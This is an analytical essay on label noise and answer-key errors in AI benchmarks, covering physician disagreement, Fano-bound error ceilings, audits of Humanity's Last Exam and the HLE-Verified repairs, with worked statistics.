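Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement was not due to a few unusually strict or lenient physicians.

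Missing information mattered more. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. It is surprising that unsettled medicine made so little difference, but the graders were judging responses, not choosing treatments. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response should mention both options.

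These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it still has no known cause. Some may be chance, since a physician might have given a different verdict on another day, and none graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells, and only 53% of their second diagnoses matched their first.

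### From split votes to a minimum error rate

If the labels for an item really do vary from person to person, the size of the split sets a minimum error for anyone who tries to predict them. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates that minimum for emotion recognition. Let p(y) be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator gives an item the label y. The entropy of the labels, measured in bits, is

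H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

It is zero when everyone agrees and rises as opinions spread out. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, connects it to the error rate e of any predictor:

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where K is the number of possible labels and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). In words, the more uncertain a person's label remains once the item is known, the more often every predictor must be wrong.

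A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.971 bits. With only two possible labels, log₂(K − 1) is zero, so h(e) must be at least 0.971 and e must be at least 40%, which agrees with the direct argument. If there are seven labels and people still divide 60/40 between two of them, the inequality guarantees only that the error is at least 14.5%, although the true minimum is still 40%. The bound is lower because entropy measures the amount of uncertainty but not its pattern, and 0.971 bits could also come from 85.5% of people choosing one label while the rest spread evenly over the other six.

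When the vote shares are known, it is better to use them directly. The exact minimum error on an item is 1 − max p(y), where max p(y) is the share of the most popular label. Inoshita uses this as the main limit and reports the Fano bound beside it.

The main test is GoEmotions, a dataset of 57,828 texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Inoshita groups these labels into seven or four classes and compares the estimated minimum error with that of a publicly available classifier. The most cautious conclusion is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible, meaning that no model could avoid it when predicting these annotators' labels from the text. With four classes, the classifier's error rate is 35.0%, so about 12 percentage points are unavoidable and no model could exceed roughly 88% accuracy. The same unavoidable error would be a smaller share of a weaker classifier's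 error.

### Too few annotators

The estimate is so conservative because the average GoEmotions text has only 3.4 annotators. Suppose opinion on a text is really split 60/40, and three people label it. All three agree 28% of the time, which gives an estimated minimum error of zero. The other 72% of the time they split two to one, which gives an estimate of one third. The average estimate is therefore 0.72 × 1/3, or 24%, well below the true minimum of 40%. With five annotators, it rises to about 30%.

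This method, called the plug-in estimate, takes the observed vote shares at face value. Other estimators try to correct for the small number of votes, and they can overshoot. In one of Inoshita's simulations, the true minimum error was 26.1%. With three annotators per item, the plug-in estimate was 7.2 points too low on average, and a correction called NSB was 6.4 points too high. With five annotators, these gaps shrank to 4.4 and 4.0 points. A third method, which uses information from similar items, was almost exactly right on average, but the simulated data came from the kind of distribution it assumes.

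On GoEmotions, whether the classifier looks saturated depends on the estimator. With seven classes, the classifier's error rate is 38.8%. The plug-in estimate of the minimum error rate is 25.8%, which leaves 13 points for a better model to gain, while the NSB estimate is 39.1%, which leaves none. Across all the methods, the estimated irreducible share of the classifier's error ranges from 38% to 103% at the study's default settings. A share above 100% is impossible because the classifier can't make fewer errors than the minimum, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimated minimum is too high.

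The 33% comes from the low end of this range and allows for careless errors, such as clicking the wrong emotion, which create disagreement unrelated to the text. Inoshita estimates how often each annotator answers at random and removes that part of the disagreement before computing the minimum. The lowest result across several settings for this step was 33.75%.

### Agreed and disputed labels in Tamil speech

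The 97.1% label ceiling for *TamilEOT*, the dataset of pauses in telephone calls, is an average over clips where two sources of labels agree and clips where they differ. In every 1,000 test clips, about 4 agreed clips and about 25 disputed ones have wrong labels. Checking only the disputed clips would have suggested an error rate of 6.5%, and checking only the agreed ones 0.7%. More checking would help most on the disputed clips, which contain about five-sixths of the errors.

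The ceiling applies only to the question of whether the speaker has finished a sentence. An earlier set of labels came from a rule that effectively tested whether the speaker meant to continue. When someone finishes one sentence and then begins another, the two criteria give opposite labels. A human listener agreed with the rule on only 44.4% of the clips it had marked as unfinished. The new labels come from an AI model that the dataset's maker chose for its agreement with that listener on the same 197 clips used to estimate the ceiling, so 97.1% may be slightly too high.

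### Questions meant to have one right answer

A limit based on people's votes does not apply to a question with a single correct answer. Experts often miss such questions, as they did on GPQA, but a perfect solver still gets the point if the answer key is right. An expert disagreement rate, such as the 18% reported for part of Humanity's Last Exam, is therefore not the share of questions that are flawed. The 60% limit applies only if the experts still disagree after seeing all the information and each other's reasons. The question then has two defensible answers, and if the question's writer is a typical expert, a solver can expect to match the key at most 60% of the time.

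It is often hard to tell which situation applies. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of their 319 medical questions, which came from MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the keyed answer. If the clinicians' misses were independent, their overall miss rate would produce about 71 such questions. The excess suggests a common cause, which could be hard questions, wrong keys or most of the clinicians having trained in Britain.

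*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a more informative procedure. At least three US physicians answered each of MedQA's 1,273 test questions. They could select several options, and they noted any missing information. They then saw the key and could change their answers. Their selections overlapped by about 50% before they saw the key and 75% afterwards. Some of that increase must come from physicians recognising their own mistakes, and some may come from deference to the key. When the researchers required three physicians to be unanimous, 3.8% of questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong key and 0.7% had more than one right answer.

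Med-Gemini, the model under test, scored 91.1% on the full set and 91.8% after the researchers removed questions with missing information or wrong keys. If they removed about 85 questions, the model must have missed only about 16 of those and matched the key on the rest. The flawed questions therefore account for little more than one of the nine percentage points it lost. When the researchers required a majority vote instead of unanimity, they removed up to 20.9% of the questions and the score rose to 92.9%, so the removed questions account for about three of the lost points. Most of the model's errors were on questions that the physicians had accepted, so it probably still had room to improve in 2024.

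A newer audit suggests that ambiguity is a bigger problem than wrong keys on the medical questions that divide today's best models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, and a second reviewer tried to defend the key for each question Claude flagged. Sixty questions remained flagged after this review. The key was wrong for four and out of date for two, another 15 had an equally defensible alternative answer, and 39 were ambiguous or badly posed. No clinician has yet confirmed these verdicts. If they are right, correcting the keys would fix only six of the 60 questions, and the others would need new wording or a key that accepts more than one answer.

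## Humanity's Last Exam: why two audits gave 29% and 18%

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had answers that conflicted with published evidence. The benchmark's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and estimated an error rate of about 18%. The two groups covered mostly the same subjects, but they defined an error differently and resolved doubtful cases differently.

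### Prizes, model tests and five-minute reviews

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, these rewards attracted qualified experts. The rewards also gave writers a reason to keep trying until a question was accepted.

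In the model test, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without pictures. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass if no more than one model chose the keyed answer, since that model might have guessed. If a model reached the keyed answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options.

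Each question that passed received one to three reviews in the first round of human checking. About 6,000 of the 13,000 remained as candidates for the final selection, and the first public release had 3,000.

Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to confirm that the answers were right, and excused them from checking a rationale in full if this would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is very little time for a question that depends on an obscure paper or on the question writer's own laboratory work. GPQA's validators had about 15 minutes each.

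After the release, the organisers paid outsiders to report major errors. This bug bounty ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers published the final set of 2,500 questions on 3 April. Phan and colleagues had removed every correctly reported error, along with questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. To find the latter, they checked by hand each question that a model answered correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them.

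Removing searchable questions made HLE a better test of knowledge, but it probably also raised the flaw rate a little. A question could be removed only if a model with search tools gave the answer in the key, so the process tended to remove questions whose keyed answers had support online and leave those whose keyed answers the literature contradicted.

### How the model test concentrates wrong keys

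About 13,000 of the 70,000 logged attempts to get a question past the models, or 18.6%, succeeded. If 3% of the attempts involved a flawed question and all of those succeeded, there would be 2,100 flawed questions among the 13,000, or 16%. In general,

flaw rate after the test = flaw rate before × (pass rate of flawed attempts ÷ pass rate of all attempts).

If only 80% of the flawed attempts succeeded, the result would be 13%. The result also depends on the starting rate, which nobody measured. A starting rate of 1% would give about 5%, and a starting rate of 5% would give 27%.

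Scale AI calls the 70,000 attempts "trial questions", but they probably include several versions of many questions, because a writer could revise a question that the models had solved and try again. The effect on the estimate depends on when writers made their mistakes. Suppose the 70,000 attempts came from 35,000 different questions. If writers made mistakes only in their first drafts, 1,050 questions (3% of 35,000) would be flawed, which is 8% of those that passed. If every revision had its own 3% risk of a mistake, the figure would still be 16%. A writer who keeps revising until the models fail will usually stop at the first version with a wrong answer key, even if the revision made the question no harder.

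Some kinds of flawed question pass the test more often than others. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes, but one with two equally defensible answers is likely to fail, because at least one model will probably give the keyed answer. If each of six models independently gave that answer half the time, a short-answer question of this second kind would pass only once in 64 tries. Real models tend to make the same choices, so more of these questions would pass, but wrong keys should still make up a larger share of the flawed questions after the test than before it. That lowers the error ceiling, because a perfect solver would match the key on fewer of the flawed questions.

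Human review could have removed many of these questions, but five minutes was often too short to tell a truly hard question from one whose writer was confident in a wrong answer. In both cases, several leading models had failed the question and the writer's rationale looked expert.

### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse began to doubt HLE's answer keys after testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It examined 321 text-only questions with a literature-search agent and asked experts in the two fields to check the answers and rationales. It found that 29 ± 3.7% of the questions had answers with "directly conflicting evidence in peer reviewed literature", according to the company's summary, quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025). FutureHouse blamed the incentives the organisers had used to build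 the benchmark.

The audit came more than three months after the bug bounty closed. If the 29% is roughly right, the bounty missed many errors in these subjects. That would be unsurprising, because bounty hunters choose what to check, and few people can check a question about sterile drug preparation or insect anatomy.

FutureHouse describes the 3.7 points as a 95% confidence interval, but the usual formula gives a margin of about 5 points. For 29% of 321 questions, the standard error is √(0.29 × 0.71/321), or 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. A margin of 3.7 points would require about 580 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in chemistry, biology and medicine, including those with pictures.

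The 3.7-point margin equals one standard error for a sample of 150 questions, since √(0.29 × 0.71/150) is 0.037. If the experts checked 150 of the 321 questions, someone may have labelled a standard error as a 95% interval. The real 95% margin would then be about 7 points, giving an interval of 22% to 36%. Alternatively, the experts may have checked 207 of the 321. The 95% margin would then correctly be 3.7 points, after the reduction statisticians can make when a sample includes much of a small, fixed set. The first explanation seems more likely, because a team might well choose a round number like 150 in advance.

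### Two disputed answers

One disputed question asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose glass ampule of medicine, meaning how long the contents can be used after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key lists one hour. The question's writer took this figure from a standard of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets rules for preparing medicines, and argued that immediate use is best practice but the formal limit is one hour.

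FutureHouse, however, read the same standard as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials but not to ampules, whose contents pharmacists must use immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the confusion, a 2019 slide on the website of California's pharmacy regulator. AI research tools that rely on this slide repeat the one-hour answer. If FutureHouse is right, the benchmark marks the correct answer wrong and gives credit to models that rely on the slide, so the match rate on this wrong key is not zero.

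The other question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been "recorded feeding on". The options are nectar, fungus, the pollen of one plant, the leaves of another, aphids from a third, and two combinations of these. The keyed answer is nectar, and the question writer's rationale refers to several papers that record snakeflies feeding on it. The writer rules out the pollen, leaves and aphids because the three plants grow only in New Zealand, where, they say, nobody has ever found a snakefly.

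FutureHouse found no record of snakeflies feeding on nectar. It did find reports of nectar feeding in related insects, and a study of stomach contents that found aphids and occasionally pollen but no nectar. This is weaker evidence than the pharmacy standard, because a missing record does not contradict the answer key and nectar would be hard to identify in a dead insect's stomach.

The organisers reply that some multiple-choice questions in HLE ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and that some outside reviewers instead looked for sources to support an open-ended answer. This fits the snakefly question well. A solver who knows that snakeflies do not live in New Zealand can rule out everything except nectar and fungus, and nectar is the more plausible of the two. The solver would earn the point even if nobody has recorded snakeflies feeding on nectar, much as GPQA solvers could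 find the right option in the faulty question about Kraus operators. But the snakefly question is about what people have recorded, so a literal reader could fairly object if no such record exists. The reply does not apply to the ampule question, which has no list of options.

### What the organisers found

Phan and colleagues had already estimated how often experts disagreed with HLE's answer keys. Before the release, they had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then looked for similar problems elsewhere, such as open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounding and submissions from writers whose questions they had often rejected. After removing or revising these, they audited a new sample of 200 and estimated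 an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set.

The 15.4% estimate comes from about 200 questions, so its 95% margin is 5 points either way, and the sample is consistent with error rates from about 10% to 20%. No whole number of questions out of 200 gives exactly 15.4%, so the organisers must have left some out or adjusted the count. The later removal of errors found through the bounty should have lowered the rate, though probably not by much. The students may also have missed mistakes or deferred too easily to a professor who defended a wrong answer.

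The review that followed FutureHouse's audit covered only biology, chemistry and health, and its disagreement rate was about 18%. The organisers do not give the number of questions or the number of reviewers for each, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The organisers do report that the rate would have been 25% under a simpler rule, in which a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

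They give two main reasons for requiring more than one dissenter. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence confirming the key that the others had missed, such as a paper several decades old. HLE also includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, and an outsider may find nothing in print to support a correct answer. Both are good reasons to distrust a single objection. But if the only evidence for a key is the writer's own unpublished work, the key is also hard to defend, because a reviewer who accepts it is mostly trusting the writer.

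The organisers add that physicians often disagree about complex health topics, as they did in HealthBench. Such disagreement may explain some of the 18%, but the disputed questions would still break HLE's own rules, which require an unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept.

### One objection or a majority

The choice of rule can change the result more than most differences between reviewers. Imagine that three reviewers check each question independently and that each wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. If one objection is enough, a sound question escapes only when all three accept it, which happens 0.9³ of the time, or 72.9%. The reviewers therefore reject 27.1% of the sound questions. If two objections are necessary, they reject only

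3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

A stricter rule also misses more real flaws. The table assumes that each reviewer detects 70% of flawed questions and that 15% of all questions are flawed.

| Rule for rejecting a question | Sound questions rejected | Flawed questions rejected | Reported flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who objects | 10% | 70% | 19% |
| Any of three objects | 27.1% | 97.3% | 38% |
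| At least two of three object | 2.8% | 78.4% | 14% |
| All three object | 0.1% | 34.3% | 5% |

With the same questions and equally skilled reviewers, the reported rate ranges from 5% to 38%. The majority rule comes closest to the true 15%, but only because its mistakes nearly cancel out. It misses flawed questions that make up 3.2% of the benchmark and wrongly rejects sound ones that make up 2.4%.

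If three reviewers checked each HLE question independently, they must have been more careful than these imaginary ones. Had each wrongly rejected 10% of sound questions, at least one of the three would have objected to 27% of the questions even if none were flawed, and the organisers report only 25%. If 18% of the questions were flawed, and each reviewer detected 90% of those and wrongly rejected 3% of the rest, at least one reviewer would have objected to 25% of the questions and a majority to 18%, matching both of the organisers' figures.

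Other combinations fit just as well. If reviewers wrongly rejected only 1.2% of the sound questions but detected only 70% of the flawed ones, a flaw rate of 23% would also give 25% and 18%. In that case, most of the lone dissenters were right, and the majority rule missed real errors. The decades-old paper shows that some lone dissenters were wrong, but a few such cases cannot establish how often that happened.

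The organisers describe a process like peer review, in which reviewers consider each other's evidence and the question's author can reply, rather than a simple vote count. This should work better than a vote when one person knows the decisive fact and can persuade the others, but worse when the author is persuasive and mistaken. The author is also a co-author of the HLE paper and may have won a prize for the question, so a neutral expert should probably make the final decision. FutureHouse had an interest in the outcome too, because any wrong answer keys had lowered its own agents' scores.

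### Rule, definition and sample

The organisers' 18% and 25% come from the same questions and reviewers, so the seven-point difference is due entirely to the rule. The organisers describe the 25% as close to FutureHouse's figure and method. If FutureHouse did in effect treat one unresolved objection as enough, the rule accounts for seven of the eleven points between the audits. The organisers' fuller process cleared seven of every 25 questions that had at least one objection. If it cleared the same share of the questions FutureHouse flagged, the 29% would fall to about 21%.

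The remaining four points could easily be due to chance. Even if each group had checked 150 questions, a four-point difference would be smaller than its standard error of about five points. The subsets also differed slightly, since FutureHouse looked only at questions without pictures and the organisers' subset explicitly included health.

The difference in definition could raise or lower FutureHouse's figure. Checking answers against published evidence will flag some correct ones, because published papers can be wrong or out of date and a question writer's newer experiment can be right. It will also miss wrong answers on topics nobody has written about, which are common in a benchmark that avoids searchable questions. The organisers' definition can instead let wrong answers pass, because a question writer can defend an answer with evidence that no outsider can check.

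People who repeated the 29% figure tended to overstate the finding. FutureHouse reported conflicting evidence, but bohaska's title calls the answers "likely wrong", and The Decoder's headline calls them "wrong or misleading". An answer such as the one about snakeflies can lack published support without being wrong. Other definitions give even larger numbers. Zhai and colleagues checked the whole benchmark in 2026 and kept only 668 questions unchanged.

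### What the gap means for scores

The 29% applies only to HLE's biology, medicine and chemistry questions, which make up about 18% of the benchmark. Flawed questions in these subjects would therefore make up about 5% of HLE at a 29% flaw rate and about 3% at an 18% flaw rate. The choice of audit changes the overall error ceiling by only about two percentage points.

Even the overall flaw rate hardly mattered for the models of 2025. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on HLE. With 15.4% of the questions flawed, its accuracy on the sound ones was between 12% and 30%, depending on how many flawed answer keys it matched. It therefore got most of the sound questions wrong, and no plausible number of wrong keys could have explained its low score.

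The choice of audit matters much more for a strong model's score on the disputed subjects. If 29% of the chemistry and biology questions are flawed, a model that scores 70% on them and matches none of the flawed answer keys has answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, so the subset is saturated. If 18% are flawed, the same model has answered only 85% of the sound questions correctly.

The organisers now maintain an updated version, HLE-Rolling, which Phan and colleagues want researchers to adopt once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The two audits suggest that this ceiling could be as low as 71% or as high as 82% in chemistry and biology, and higher still for models that give some of the same wrong answers as the key. To narrow the range, the two groups could exchange their lists of disputed questions, with each reviewer's verdict recorded before any discussion. New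 experts could then focus on the questions that only one group rejected.

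## HLE-Verified: re-judging and repairing every question

FutureHouse and HLE's organisers each checked a few subjects and published an error rate. In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, including members of the team that builds its Qwen language models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in HLE. They repaired the flawed ones where they could and ran the same models on the old and new versions. The change in each model's score shows how many points it lost to the flaws, and from that we can estimate how many questions had flaws that affected scores.

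### Two rounds of checking

The reviewers divided each item into its problem, its final answer and its rationale. In the first round, outside experts in the subject judged whether each part was valid. Several leading models then tried the question and were scored by pass@8, which records whether any of eight attempts reaches the keyed answer. Experts inside the project weighed both kinds of evidence and kept an item unchanged only if they had positive reasons to believe that the problem and answer were correct.

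Items that looked flawed but repairable went to a second round. Two teams of experts worked separately, correcting the problem first, then the worked solution, then the answer, while preserving what the question was meant to test. Language models generated further repairs, and the project's own experts chose one version or combined several. This round concentrated on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where the project team expected reviewers could settle the right answer. If an item depended on unusual assumptions, needed a source the reviewers lacked or still divided the experts, they labelled it uncertain.

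HLE-Verified kept 668 items, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. (The first version of the paper kept 641 and revised 1,170.) The revised and uncertain items make up nearly three-quarters of HLE, but they are not all necessarily flawed. Some revised items had faults only in the rationale, which graders ignore, and an uncertain item may be sound.

### Types of error

The table gives the most common fault in the problems and in the answers of the revised items. Each percentage is a share of the faults recorded in that part of the item, so it does not show how many questions were faulty.

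| Subject | Problems | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation or formatting, 40.0% | Wrong answer, 89.4% |
| Physics | Ambiguous or contradictory wording, 57.1% | Wrong answer, 80.0% |
| Chemistry | Notation or formatting, 56.5% | Wrong answer, 71.4% |
| Biology and medicine | False premise, 33.3% | Wrong answer, 97.2% |
| Computer science | Notation or formatting, 94.6% | Wrong answer, 78.1% |

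Some of the formatting repairs probably made no difference to the correct answer, since a solver can often understand a question despite a broken symbol, but a wrong answer in the key always matters.

Among the items that failed the first round, the reviewers judged 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine to be wrong. They left fewer than 4% undecided in these subjects, but two-thirds to three-quarters undecided in physics, engineering and the humanities. The uncertain group therefore depends heavily on which subjects the reviewers found hard to judge.

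### Two repaired answers

One revised question concerns speculative decoding, a way of making a language model generate text faster. A draft model proposes the next token (a word or part of one), and a target model accepts the proposal t with probability

min(1, P_target(t)/P_draft(t)),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to t. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check where the same model plays both roles. The old key was "less than 1". Its writer argued that the two roles use different routines on the graphics processor, which round their results slightly differently. The reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1.

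The new key is correct for the algorithm on paper, and the old key is correct for a program running on real hardware, where rounding can lower the acceptance rate. The average acceptance rate is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the draft and target probabilities. If the draft model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.500 each, and rounding turns these into 0.501 and 0.499 in the target, the rate is 0.500 + 0.499 = 0.999. The reviewers say the old answer confuses theory with implementation, but someone running a sanity check may well be asking about the program. Adding "in exact arithmetic" to the question would have removed the ambiguity.

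A repaired mathematics question leaves no such doubt. It asks for the dimension of a space from algebraic geometry, written H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹ ⊗ O(2)). A standard result called the Euler sequence turns this into a problem about ordinary polynomials. The space consists of all lists of n + 1 linear expressions L₀, …, Lₙ in the variables x₀, …, xₙ that satisfy

x₀L₀ + x₁L₁ + … + xₙLₙ = 0.

Each expression has n + 1 coefficients, so there are (n + 1)² numbers to choose. The left-hand side is a quadratic polynomial with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which must all be zero. These conditions are independent, because any quadratic polynomial can be written as such a sum. The dimension is therefore

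(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2,

which is the reviewers' new key. For n = 1 it gives 4 − 3 = 1, and the only solutions are L₀ = x₁, L₁ = −x₀ and their multiples. The old key was a different formula, and the reviewers found that it already failed for small values of n.

### Scores before and after repair

Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions, with five attempts at each. The revised items here are only those whose problem or answer changed. The figures come from the paper's results table, because its prose gives slightly different gains for several models. The last column divides the gain on the full set by the gain on the revised items.

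| Model | Full set, before → after | Gain | Revised items, before → after | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 → 48.2 | 7.78 | 18.99 → 48.93 | 29.94 | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 → 46.8 | 7.85 | 20.03 → 50.16 | 30.13 | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 → 43.3 | 9.95 | 14.44 → 52.48 | 38.04 | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00 → 38.8 | 8.80 | 14.20 → 48.16 | 33.96 | 25.9% |
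| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.00 → 38.2 | 8.20 | 14.20 → 48.48 | 34.28 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90 → 36.4 | 11.50 | 7.87 → 47.45 | 39.58 | 29.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.94 → 29.0 | 9.06 | 8.25 → 43.07 | 34.82 | 26.0% |

The models gained roughly 8 to 12 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the revised items, where they had matched the old answer keys only 8% to 20% of the time. The only change in the ranking was that the repairs separated two tied models. One of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, was built by the team's own company and finished 0.6 points behind the other. This is mild evidence that the team did not favour its own model.

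### How many flaws affected scores

If the models' scores on the other items stayed the same, the gain on the full set equals the share of items that were revised multiplied by the gain on those items. Gemini 3 Pro's gains give a share of 7.78 ÷ 29.94, or 26%.

For five of the seven models, the ratio is between 25.9% and 26.2%. The two exceptions may be errors in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical scores before repair in both columns, which is an unlikely coincidence, and the paper's text reports a gain of 8.92 points for the Qwen model, which would make its ratio 26.0%. The close agreement suggests that the uncertain items stayed in the full set after the repairs, because removing them would have changed each model's score by a different amount.

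The text-only part of Phan and colleagues' benchmark has 2,158 questions, so 26% is about 560. If questions with and without pictures were revised at the same rate, about 990 of the 1,143 revised items are text-only, and more than 40% of those had changes only in the rationale.

A flaw rate of 26% is well above the 15.4% that HLE's organisers estimated for the whole benchmark, and sampling error can't fully explain the gap. The students who did the earlier audit may have missed mistakes. The Alibaba team also counted formatting repairs, and may have changed some correct answers.

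### Why the repaired questions look easy

The same figures imply each model's accuracy on the items that kept their problem and answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.42% on the full set and 18.99% on the revised 26%, so it must have scored about 48% on the other 74%, close to its 49% on the repaired items. But Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 24% on the unrevised items and 43% on the repaired ones. All seven models scored higher on the repaired items than on the unrevised ones, by 1 to 19 points.

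The original model test would produce this pattern because it removed most easy questions except those with wrong keys. Correcting such a key leaves an easy question in the benchmark. If this explanation is right, the high scores after repair are evidence that the old keys were wrong.

The uncertain items may also contribute, since some have unrepaired flaws that lower scores on the unrevised part. They can't explain the whole difference for Grok, because even if it had missed every uncertain item, its score on the other unrevised ones would be only about 38%. Another possibility is that the reviewers sometimes changed a correct key to the answer that models tend to give.

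### The ceiling, with and without the uncertain items

With a flaw rate of 26% and a match rate of 0.2, the error ceiling is 1 − 0.26 × 0.8, or about 79%. But the 0.2 comes from models that could solve only half of the repaired questions. A perfect solver would probably match more of the old keys, because some repairs, such as corrected notation, left the right answer unchanged.

We can estimate how often this happened. Gemini 3 Pro matched the key on 19% of the revised items before repair and 49% afterwards. If all its earlier matches were on items whose key was already right, the old key was right for 19 ÷ 49, or 39%, of the items it could solve. The same calculation gives 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 17% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If these shares also hold for the items the models couldn't solve, a perfect solver would match the old key on between about 20% and 40% of the revised items, and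 the ceiling is between 79% and 84%.

The 689 uncertain items make up 27.6% of HLE. If all of them are flawed, the flaw rate rises from 26% to about 54%. If they are flawed as often as the items the reviewers could settle, the rate is 36% (0.26 ÷ 0.724).

| Uncertain items that are flawed | Flaw rate | Ceiling, g = 0 | Ceiling, g = 0.2 | Ceiling, g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
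| As many as among the settled items | 36% | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| All | 54% | 46% | 57% | 68% |

These figures depend on the assumptions that every change to a problem or answer was justified and that no flaws remain in the 668 kept items or the items where only the rationale changed. They also depend on the 26% from text-only questions holding for the whole benchmark, and on a perfect solver matching the keys of flawed uncertain items as often as those of the revised ones. The first and last rows are bounds only if these assumptions hold. If a fifth of the changes were unnecessary, the flaw rate in the first row would fall to 21%, and the ceiling with a match rate of 0.2 would rise to 83%.

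### When models help to judge their own test

Models played a large part in deciding which items to repair and how. In the first round, the project's experts saw the models' answers before deciding whether to keep a question. In the second, the team gave a repairing model the problem, the old answer and earlier responses from other models. In another prompt, the team told a model to act as "final adjudicator" between three candidate repairs, with the option of rejecting them all. Zhai and colleagues treat this output as supporting evidence and leave the decision to experts. They also tell reviewers not to take agreement among models as proof.

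Even so, an expert who has just read the same answer from several models may find it hard to judge the question independently. For example, in 100 revised items, the reviewers might correct a wrong key in 80 and replace a correct key with a mistake that the models share in the other 20. A model that solves 40% of the first group would earn 32 points, and if it repeats the shared mistake on 90% of the second, it would earn 18 more. Its score on the revised items would be 50%, close to the real results, although more than a third of its points would be for wrong answers.

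After repair, the models still missed about half of the revised items, so the reviewers can't simply have adopted the models' usual answers. But a smaller bias of the kind in the example would be hard to see in the overall scores.

Better calibration doesn't show that the new answers are right either. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 63 to 28 on the revised items, and the team takes such improvements as a sign that its repairs worked. But the error would fall just as much if the reviewers had replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model gave confidently. Models also became about 2 to 11 points more confident after the reviewers repaired faulty problem statements. This is somewhat better evidence, but it suggests only that the new wording was clearer, not that the new answers were right.

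Using models to find suspicious items can also make the estimated flaw rate too low, as in Epoch AI's review of GPQA Diamond. When the models make the same mistake as the question writer, the outside expert has to find the error without their help.

### Relabelling two logic datasets by hand

A smaller project gave models much less influence over the corrected answers. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked two datasets that test whether a model can translate English sentences into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and" and "not". Each answer key is a formula, and a program can test whether a model's formula is logically equivalent to it.

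Two reviewers with training in mathematics and logic examined 275 items from FOLIO and the first 100 in the MALLS test set. Each took half of the items, then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct for 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and settled these disagreements by discussion. A language model suggested meanings for the symbols, which the reviewers checked by hand, but they judged the formulas themselves. The procedure did not use answers from the models that the team later evaluated.

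The formula was wrong in 117 of the FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of the MALLS items. With the corrected versions, three models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points on FOLIO and 16 to 20 on MALLS.

To compare these gains with those on HLE-Verified, we can divide them by the share of wrong formulas. If scores on the other items did not change, the three models gained 26 to 55 points on the corrected items, and the seven models in the HLE study gained 30 to 40. Large gains can therefore occur even when reviewers do not work from model answers, so the size of the HLE gains alone is not a reason to suspect the repairs. The comparison is rough because Brunello and colleagues also corrected the list of symbols given to the models, which may have made the task easier.

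As a control, the reviewers also examined 213 formulas from a third dataset, which instructors had already validated with an automatic tool, and found no errors. If they tended to reject correct formulas, they should have rejected some of these. The test would have been stronger if these formulas had been mixed in with the others, so that the reviewers didn't know which ones were supposed to be right. Giving the Alibaba team's reviewers a similar set of HLE questions with independently proven answers would show how often they "repair" questions that have no errors.

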